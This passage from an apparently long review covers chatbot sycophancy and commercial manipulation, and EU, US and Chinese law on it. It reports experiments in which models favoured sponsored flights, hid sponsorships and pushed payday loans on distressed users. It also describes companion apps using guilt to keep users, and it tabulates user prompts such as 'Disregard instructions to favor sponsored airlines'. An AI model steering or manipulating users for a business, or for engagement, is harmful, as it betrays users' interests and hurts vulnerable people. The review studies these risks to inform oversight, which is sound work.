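where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the cheaper one, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. A high α means that a model leans toward the sponsored flight regardless of the circumstances. A high β means that it takes account of what the extra cost means to the customer, and a high γ that it takes account of what the site earns. Suppose the fares are $1,300 and $600. The extra $700 is 140% of a $500 budget but only 0.35% of $200,000, so a model with a high β will spare the first customer and not the second.

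Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. The pattern was stronger when Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to around 90%.

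The models followed a vague instruction to favor the sponsor, mainly when the customer could afford the sponsored flight, rather than selling as if they earned a commission. A firm that wanted its chatbot to maximize income would have to give it stronger instructions or train it for that goal. This pattern gives poorer customers some protection, but not much. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither, they recommended the more expensive one 31.5% of the time.

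In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a more expensive sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but they did find bias in how the flights were presented. Grok described the sponsored flight more favorably in about 96% of these replies, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

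Claude 4.5 Opus never left out the sponsored flight's price, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the replies that mentioned the flight, compared with an average of 65% across models. These disclosure figures are among the least certain in the study because a language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same set of replies to this kind of request, the share with an undisclosed sponsorship was 5%, 33% or 34%, depending on the judge.

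### Payday loans for people in financial distress

The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. A simulated user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Wu and colleagues had instructed the model to promote well-known payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so it could have followed the instruction without recommending them. Nine of the ten models tested still recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini reached 100% in one setting. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in 0% to 1% of replies, which shows that a developer can prevent this behavior.

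Maier and colleagues repeated the test on 12 models, ten of them open. They counted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as promoting payday lenders in all 200 attempts, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. But they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan," even if it was a warning. From a manual check of 30 replies, they estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since even finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%. The true rates are probably high, but the method is not precise enough to show that the two GPT models promoted lenders every time.

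The test also included only users in distress, so it can't show whether models target them more than other users. Jiang and colleagues provide that evidence by comparing distressed customers with calm ones. The payday test adds an example of more severe harm. Choosing the wrong airline voucher costs a few hundred dollars once, whereas a payday loan can leave someone borrowing again to repay it.

### How well the results hold up

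Maier and colleagues confirmed the main finding about flights. The rate of sponsored recommendations averaged 46.9% across their ten open models, ranging from 17% to 81%, and was 53.0% for the two OpenAI models.

Their work also shows how much the exact figures depend on the way replies are judged. Their first attempt gave a rate of 4.7% because the judging model used up its allotted text on reasoning and never reached a verdict. Even after they fixed such errors, the rate for the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. Differences of ten or twenty points between studies may therefore mean little.

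The α of 0.81 that Maier and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 is doubtful confirmation of the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues had found, because the two figures appear to be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The values of α published by Wu and colleagues all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities, so the comparison would be between 69% and 86%.

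### What users can do by changing their request

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions that a customer could make to the request for a flight.

| Addition to the request | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
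| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked better than anything the researchers tried from the site's side. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues had found that such an instruction could backfire. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when told to consider only the customer.

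The paper's title credits the table, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone was nearly as effective, and the researchers did not test the table alone. Most of the benefit may come from stating a criterion that leaves the model no discretion to favor anyone.

This limits the advice to purchases where the user can state such a criterion. It suits flights, which people choose mostly on price and schedule, but not novels, therapists or birthday presents. Users also have to suspect that they need a defense, and most of the people choosing books did not. The travel site in these tests did not try to counter the defense. A firm that wanted to protect its commissions could tell the model to keep certain flights out of any table, though no one has tested how well that would work.

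Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons, and they expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can gain. They concede that neither would help someone considering a payday loan, who cannot shop around. They see safety training by the developer as the only protection available in that case.

### Whether flattery would sell more

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the models to promote something. The results show that current models can redirect choices when a business asks them to, and that most comply at the customer's expense. These results are not evidence that ChatGPT or any other service does this, and OpenAI says it keeps ads out of its answers. Outsiders could check by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers favor advertisers.

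The experiments also did not test whether deference affects spending. None varied how much the chatbot flattered people, or how close they felt to it, and then measured what they bought. A direct test would give two chatbots the same products and sales instructions, make only one flattering, and let people spend their own money.

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted a chatbot's competence more after it had approved of their behavior, and that trust might extend to its product recommendations. But this is an inference from ratings of personal advice, and the book experiment suggests that a chatbot can sell effectively without flattery, by describing the alternatives with little enthusiasm.

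Deference can also make selling harder. A deferential chatbot books the airline the customer asks for, and the models that pushed a sponsored flight instead were putting the sponsor's wishes before the user's. Flattery seems more likely to lead to a sale when the user already half wants the product. Someone hesitating over an expensive coat needs only to read that they have worked hard and deserve it, and a chatbot that tends to take its user's side might write that without being told to by a sponsor.

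## What laws and regulators do about emotional manipulation by chatbots

The European Union bans manipulation by AI systems, but only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Most flattery and pleas for users to stay don't meet that threshold. Consumer law, advertising rules and newer laws on companion apps cover some of what the ban leaves out. In the United States, state laws on companion apps mainly require disclosure and a plan for users in crisis, so regulators who object to emotional pressure usually have to rely on general consumer law.

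### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in harmful ways. Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities that result from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation." Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

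The act does not define manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind courts, describe manipulative techniques as those designed to influence behavior in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so. These techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation.

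For legal purposes, this settles two of the philosophers' disputes about manipulation. The ban covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, as well as hidden ones, and it applies even if nobody intends to manipulate. The Commission explains that a system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation earns good ratings during reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament.

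An exception covers manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental," provided the company has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. Suppose a companion chatbot begs users to stay because its training text included many romance novels. Its maker could try to rely on this exception, but its case would be weak if it had never checked how the chatbot responds when users say goodbye.

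The technique must also materially distort behavior. Under Article 5(1)(a), this means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. Authorities don't need to prove that this has already happened, only that the system is capable of it. They normally consider the average member of the group the system affects, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalized. This matters for flattery that targets a small minority of users, because it might mislead them without affecting the average user.

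Finally, the distorted behavior must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up.

The Commission gives one example of a companion app that breaks the ban and one of an app that does not. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, which encourages addiction-like behavior and could lead to suicidal behavior. The second also uses human-like features and responds to emotion, which increases engagement, but it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Increasing engagement through emotional design is therefore not enough to break the ban. A regulator would also need evidence about users' welfare, which is still limited for adults.

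### A farewell message and a sales pitch under the ban

Suppose a lonely adult says goodbye to a companion app, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?" The user stays a little longer. Suppose also that a financial chatbot tells an unemployed user who is deep in debt, "You've handled this so sensibly, and a short-term loan is the sensible next step." It doesn't mention the interest rate or the commission the lender pays the chatbot's operator.

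| Element | Farewell message | Flattering loan pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, if the app regularly uses guilt to keep people | Probably, because it leaves out the cost and the commission |
| Material distortion of behavior | Doubtful for a single message | Likely, if the user would have refused the loan when properly informed |
| Significant harm | Unlikely from one message, possible if repeated appeals create dependence | Likely, if the loan makes the debt much worse |
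| Vulnerability covered by Article 5(1)(b) | Not loneliness, though being a child would count | Unemployment or excessive debt may count |

A chatbot's guilt-inducing reply to a user's goodbye would be hard to prosecute by itself. Such replies delayed people only briefly in the farewell experiments, so a regulator would have to show that they harm people who receive them for months. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed, but the experiments did not cover long-term users.

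A company's knowledge of its customers would also matter, because the Commission considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Claypool (2026) cites a Harvard case study of Replika in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen. The company behind Replika had found in its own research that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, emotional trauma or divorce. A company with such findings would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect vulnerable users.

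Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission considers it something anyone may experience, not a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting loneliness can still violate Article 5(1)(a), but the authority must then show that the technique impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such requirement, so it protects children more readily than lonely adults. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates emotions, encourages unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it.

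The loan pitch resembles another of the Commission's examples, in which a system targets people in poor neighborhoods and dire financial circumstances with ads for predatory financial products. If the chatbot had instead talked the user into a $150 airline voucher, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. So the ban could cover the worst conduct in the experiments with hidden business goals, but not most of it.

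Both the business using a chatbot and the maker of the underlying model could be responsible. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, and it expects businesses that use those chatbots not to bypass the safeguards. It also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the highest fines, which favors companies in doubtful cases.

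The Commission treats praise and appeals to emotion as lawful persuasion if the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A chatbot that encourages a user before an interview, at the user's request, is unlikely to break the ban.

### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Under the Commission's guidance, such decisions include continuing to use a service, as well as buying something. A chatbot's plea to stay is aimed at that decision, so the directive arguably fits the farewell message better than the AI Act does.

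On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would write the broader meaning of "transactional decision" into the law itself. The proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position when the Commission published it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The blog adds that the rules would apply a year after the regulation enters into force.

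Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would cover any business with an online interface. A company might still argue that a sentence its model generates is not part of the interface's design, though the words "organising or operating" weaken that argument.

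The proposal also includes a list of deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report, summarizes ten practices from a draft that leaked two days before publication. Two of them resemble tactics researchers have found in companion apps: presenting refusal of an offer as a bad choice, and constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made. Another is sending notifications that falsely imply someone has contacted the user. The leaked draft also had provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law.

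The proposal would also define vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act's second ban does. Besides disability, age and credulity, it refers to "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement or severe isolation might qualify, though everyday loneliness probably would not.

For infringements that affect much of the EU, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm each year (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That figure includes the value of lost time, which is most of what users lose when a chatbot prolongs a conversation they are trying to end.

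Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it leaves users with too much responsibility for protecting themselves. One example is the option to disable addictive features such as endless scrolling, described in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Endless scrolling and autoplay are simple to switch off, but it is less clear what a user would switch off in a chatbot whose appeal lies in what it writes.

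### Rules on advertising

The AI Act does not treat personalized advertising as manipulative in itself, but the Commission's guidelines give examples of advertising that is. In one, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. In another, a chatbot's advertisements exploit users' emotional dependence to push them into very harmful financial decisions. The second example resembles what researchers have warned about, though the Commission presents it as an illustration, not a case it has found.

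Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit advertisements targeted through profiling when the business knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, or when the business uses legally sensitive data such as information about health or sexual orientation. This would cover a diagnosis of depression, but generally not loneliness or money trouble unless it revealed something in a protected category. The Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

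OpenAI's own written advertising policy is stricter than this, but the company can change it at any time, and users cannot easily check whether it is followed.

Laws against hidden advertising would apply more directly to sponsored recommendations. EU consumer law already requires businesses to disclose paid placement in search results and to say when they have paid for editorial content that promotes a product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, treats disguised advertising as deceptive. These rules could stop a chatbot from secretly promoting a sponsor, but they might not stop it from labeling the sponsored product and then describing the alternatives without enthusiasm. Even with labels, most people in the Kindle experiment chose a sponsored book.

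### Laws on companion products

California was among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. Its SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) became law on October 13, 2025, and took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition can include a general assistant, but it excludes customer service bots and some others.

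Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator.

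The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis from September 2025, states that the bill's purpose is to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots." But the final law contains almost nothing about manipulation. According to another of the Legislature's analyses, an earlier version would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive engagement and required independent audits. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed that version. Lawmakers dropped both provisions before passing the bill. The break reminder for minors is the only remaining duty that directly concerns how long people use a companion.

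A companion chatbot could therefore answer a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" and still comply with SB 243, as long as the user knows it is an AI. Several people in the studies of companion relationships felt guilty even though they knew their companion was an AI.

California came closer to regulating deference itself with AB 1064, a bill to protect children. It would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. It also covered chatbots that put engagement ahead of their safety measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a complete ban on minors' use. A later bill would extend SB 243's protections for minors, but the changes described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's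 analysis concern sexual content and when the company's duties begin.

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires a notice, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that the companion is not human. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes these provisions as similar to California's. New York's definition of a companion includes systems that ask unprompted questions about a user's emotions. Such questions can prolong a conversation, but the law uses them only to identify which products need notices and does not restrict them.

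The draft rules that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 went much further. They would bar providers of human-like interactive AI from designing it with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. They would also ban "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when someone shows signs of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use.

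The draft also said that a companion service would have to offer an easy way to leave and stop promptly when the user asked, whether by pressing a button or typing a request. This would prohibit replies such as "No, you're not going" without any need to prove harm. The requirement to monitor people's emotions has a drawback, because a company could use the same information to work out who is most receptive to an appeal.

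| Measure | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | Response to suicidal users | Restrictions on engagement or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yes, if users might be misled, and always for known minors | Yes | Break reminders for minors |
| New York's companion law | Yes, repeated every three hours | Yes | None beyond the repeated notice |
| China's December 2025 draft | Yes | Yes, including human intervention | No dependence by design, no obstruction when users leave, reminders after two hours |

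The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The CHAT Act, another 2025 Senate bill, would require parental consent before a minor could use a companion. As introduced, both bills focus on keeping children away from certain products or content and would do little about a companion that pressures an adult to stay in a conversation. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law by early January 2027.

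### Europe's proposal for children's chatbots

The European Commission proposed its own rules for minors, the KIDS Act, on September 17, 2026. Under Article 14, makers of companion and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small companies, keep monitoring them afterward. Social networks and games would not be allowed to activate such chatbots automatically or encourage minors to use them.

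This goes beyond California's and New York's laws because it concerns the relationship that develops over many conversations. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message looks dangerous, but over several months the child may come to rely on it instead of people.

By default, chatbots also could not use what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The Commission is concerned that memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Research on deference partly supports this concern, since models tend to agree more readily when they have a profile of the user. The safety exception matters because, as Roeingh points out, forgetting can also be dangerous, for example if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the previous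 evening.

Another gap in the proposal, according to Roeingh, is that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models. A company could stop a companion chatbot from declaring love and still train it on approval ratings that favor flattery. The company would be responsible if the resulting chatbot was likely to create dependence, but the law would not prohibit the training method.

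### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry and obtain internal records that outside researchers never see, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

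A month earlier, two former FTC officials and a former official of the federal consumer finance agency had listed questions about deference for companies in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025). One is whether a company has compared flattering and less flattering versions of a chatbot and measured the effect on retention or paid subscriptions. Another is whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages. Honest answers would do much to show whether deference makes money and whether a company knew that it did.

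The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The agency has used its powers against dark patterns in several large cases. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players into unwanted purchases. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over how it enrolled people in Prime and made it hard to cancel.

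Those cases concerned money that people had not meant to spend. A few extra seconds of chat would be a much weaker basis for an unfairness claim, though the FTC can add up small injuries to many people. It would have a stronger case if a companion chatbot used guilt to make it harder for someone to cancel a subscription, because federal law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

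Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law against Replika, restricting the app in 2023 and fining its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) emphasizes the app's failure to verify users' ages. The regulator also found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data. Replika is built on emotional attachment, but the regulator did not rule on whether it manipulates its users.

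American state officials have addressed deference more directly. In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Character Technologies, Luka and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs." They wanted the companies to test for such outputs before release, accept independent audits and keep revenue decisions separate from safety decisions. The letter has no legal force, but it warns the companies that states may treat deference as a violation of existing consumer law. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies under the state's consumer protection law, accusing the company of manipulating children and putting profit ahead of their safety.

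Families have also cited chatbots' deference in lawsuits. In a suit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to create psychological dependence, partly through its sycophancy. OpenAI denies causing the death and argues that the teenager used ChatGPT in ways its terms prohibit. Character Technologies, which faced several similar cases, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Mills reports that companion platforms have settled five wrongful-death cases. Settlements can compensate families and push companies to change, but they don't produce a court ruling on whether deference is a product defect.

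### Objections about vagueness and free speech

Companies need to know in advance what a law prohibits, and "emotional dependence" is hard to define. Roeingh notes that a child might return to the same companion chatbot and find comfort in it without obvious harm. This becomes a problem when the chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Even then, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold or, as Newsom feared with AB 1064, exclude minors altogether.

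The problem is smaller for rules about specific behavior. An inspector can test whether a companion chatbot stops when a user says goodbye, much as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit. But specific rules are easier to get around. A company barred from obstructing a goodbye could have the chatbot send an affectionate notification an hour later.

In the United States, companies can also argue that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment. Character Technologies made this argument in a Florida case over a teenager's death. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

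The argument would be stronger against some rules than others. A law against excessive validation would require officials to decide which opinions a chatbot may express about its user, and courts are usually suspicious of rules based on the content of speech. A requirement to disclose that the user is talking to an AI is easier to defend because it adds a fact without restricting what else the chatbot can say. This may help explain why American lawmakers have favored disclosure, even though it does little for users who already know they are talking to an AI.

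Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that try to create "emotional intimacy," and critics have called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. Adults who value their companion chatbots may reasonably object when a government decides that the intimacy is bad for them. That objection is weaker against a rule that stops a chatbot from pressuring people who have already decided to leave.

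## Proposals to remove the incentive to flatter and retain users

Most of these laws restrict what chatbots may do but leave their makers' incentives unchanged. Even if a law bars a chatbot from hindering users who try to end a conversation, its maker can still earn more when they stay. Researchers and policy groups have therefore proposed changing how companies train chatbots, measure their success and earn money from them. Each proposal would weaken one of the assumptions behind the warning that companies can profit from deferential chatbots.

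| Proposal | Premise it would undercut | What would be measured | Who would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for long-term well-being | Training exploits receptive users even if nobody intends it | Regret, progress toward goals and life satisfaction, days or weeks later | The developer, with users' consent |
| Testing before release | Nothing restrains firms or their training methods | Unjustified agreement and pressure on users | The developer or outside testers |
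| Disclosing success measures | Firms take advantage of what they learn about users | What counts toward pay and release decisions | The company, in answers to regulators |
| Auditing live products | A chatbot can single out receptive users | Differences in how it treats different people | Independent researchers |
| Separating advice from advertising | More trust brings in more money | Whether payment changes recommendations | Outside testers |
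| A legal duty of loyalty | Firms may act against users' interests | Whether a firm put its own interests first | Courts and regulators |

### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that helps think a problem through, or a "coach" that challenges them when it matters. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

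In one example, a user keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering once that the other person is probably just busy does no harm, but repeating that answer for weeks may delay an honest look at the relationship. Ratings of single answers don't measure this cumulative harm.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that might remove the incentive to flatter and retain users, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider someone else's perspective. The second comes from a separate model trained to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third comes from following users over time and favors whole conversations that led to less regret.

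Firms would probably start with the signal that is easiest to measure, which is also the easiest to game. A chatbot could learn to ask "How might she see it?" in every reply without helping anyone. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would first have to check whether such features predict outcomes that matter.

Follow-up surveys can mislead in a different way because people who had a bad experience may not answer them. Suppose a chatbot's advice helped 600 of 1,000 users. If half of those 600 answer the survey but only a tenth of the other 400 do, the firm receives 340 answers, 88% of them positive, although the advice helped only 60% of users. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale would not fix this.

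Researchers could run a trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues, randomly assigning people to a well-being mode or the ordinary chatbot and surveying them again later. They would also need to keep track of people who dropped out.

The larger problem is that people who choose a coach probably want criticism already, while those who reward flattery would tend to stay with the default. In the training simulations, a chatbot learned to exploit a vulnerable 2% of users, and an optional mode would help people like them only if they switched it on. Anderson and colleagues' position paper does not test such a mode, so it is also unknown whether many people would use one.

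Some developers might prefer to change only the product's instructions and interface, not the model's training. Anderson and colleagues argue that training a model for approval would keep working against those changes. That is plausible for flattery learned in training, but OpenAI apparently removed ChatGPT's teaser endings without retraining any model.

The 2026 paper *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* proposes a more radical change of interface. It favors tools that users operate with sliders, rule editors or structured searches, and chatbots that offer several perspectives on questions with no single answer. A slider can't validate a user's anger, but people who want company are unlikely to accept one as a substitute for a chatbot.

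### Testing before release and auditing afterward

Georgetown Law lists seven public tests and studies of sycophancy and related behavior, including DarkBench, a test for dark patterns. It asks companies which measures they use before a release and whether they will publish the results. Researchers at the Dresden University of Technology want to require risk assessments before such products reach the market (TU Dresden, 2025).

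Anderson and colleagues propose that developers repeat the same scenarios after every major update and compare which groups of users the chatbot agrees with and which it criticizes. A good average score can hide bad treatment of a few people. A tester could send the same message from a user who seems dependent on the chatbot and from one who does not, then check whether the advice changes.

A developer can still train its model on the published scenarios and pass without making the chatbot more candid in other situations. Outside testers could make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret. Companies could also remove only the behavior that people complain about. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that apps should reconsider manipulative farewells, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others." A firm that followed the second suggestion could keep the most effective tactic,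 the "one more thing" teaser.

Tests before release also miss what changes later, such as a user's stored history or a new standing instruction. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, the research institute Data & Society therefore recommends that states require audits after release, records of model changes and a clear process for giving independent researchers access. It also recommends deadlines for answering users' complaints, with human review of high-risk ones. California's lawmakers replaced the outside audits in SB 243 with self-reporting, one of several amendments that led some of the bill's supporters to withdraw their backing, according to the California Legislature.

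An auditor who reads messages at random will see few personal ones from vulnerable users. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about 190 of these, and if vulnerable users sent 2% of them, the auditor would see about four. Many people could still be affected, since Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they use chatbots for personal matters.

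To find enough relevant conversations, auditors would have to search for the most private ones. They could protect users' privacy by creating test accounts, but new accounts would not capture relationships that users develop with a chatbot over months. Auditors could study those relationships by asking users to donate their chat histories, though the people who agree may not be typical.

An audit limited to products sold as companions would miss much of the use of chatbots for companionship. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category." It recommends closer partnerships between companies, which hold the data, and universities, which can study it more independently. These would probably produce better evidence than either side could alone, but they are a weaker check than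 audits required by law because a company can choose its partners and end the arrangement.

### Changing what firms count

Georgetown Law asks about executives' pay and experiments with flattery. It also asks whether companies consider sycophancy when they evaluate staff, how they separate accuracy from user satisfaction in training, and whether they have decided how much their chatbots remember based on what makes users willing to pay.

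Companies could answer such questions truthfully and still keep the incentive. A firm that stops rewarding staff for minutes of use might reward them for daily users or satisfaction scores instead, and flattery can raise both. Regulators would learn more from records of release decisions, including the versions a company rejected and the figures it compared, though disclosure changes little unless someone acts on it.

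Georgetown Law also asks how companies separate revenue decisions from safety-critical decisions about a model's behavior. Newspapers have long tried to keep advertising staff from influencing articles. A chatbot maker could similarly bar its advertising staff from setting training targets, and it could record who approved each change to the model. Outsiders could then check the result by comparing accounts with and without ads.

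Such a separation can exist formally but have little effect in practice. If sales fall whenever the chatbot tells users they don't need to buy anything, executives will notice even if the two teams never communicate. The separation also wouldn't affect a subscription app, which benefits from users' attachment without showing ads, or a travel site that licenses a model and writes its own instructions.

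A legal duty of loyalty would cover all of these businesses. Trustees and lawyers already have this duty, which requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data. Applied to chatbots, it could forbid a company from using a lonely person's confidences to keep them subscribed, even if nobody could prove serious harm.

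The duty's breadth is also its main weakness. A company could argue that affirmation is in the interests of users who ask for it, and a judge would have to decide what those interests are. The company might also ask users to waive the duty in terms of service that few read. Proving disloyalty would usually require internal records showing why the company chose one version of its chatbot over another, so the duty would work better alongside disclosure.

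De Freitas's own proposals, in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), are narrower. He suggests that regulators require app makers to justify making their chatbots humanlike and to explain how they are preparing for the risks of emotional attachment. He also advises firms to try updates first on less invested users, such as those on the free version, which could spare devoted users a distressing change. But dependence is hard to detect by testing casual users, and OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update missed the problem partly because participants liked the new version.

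Other proposals limit use directly. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* suggests setting time limits and daily caps, and removing simulated empathy and memory of past chats. Without memory, a chatbot would have less information for targeting users, and a cap would limit what a firm can earn from longer use. The article concedes that these are partial solutions and that users may find ways around them. A cap could also cut someone off during a crisis.

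### Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine

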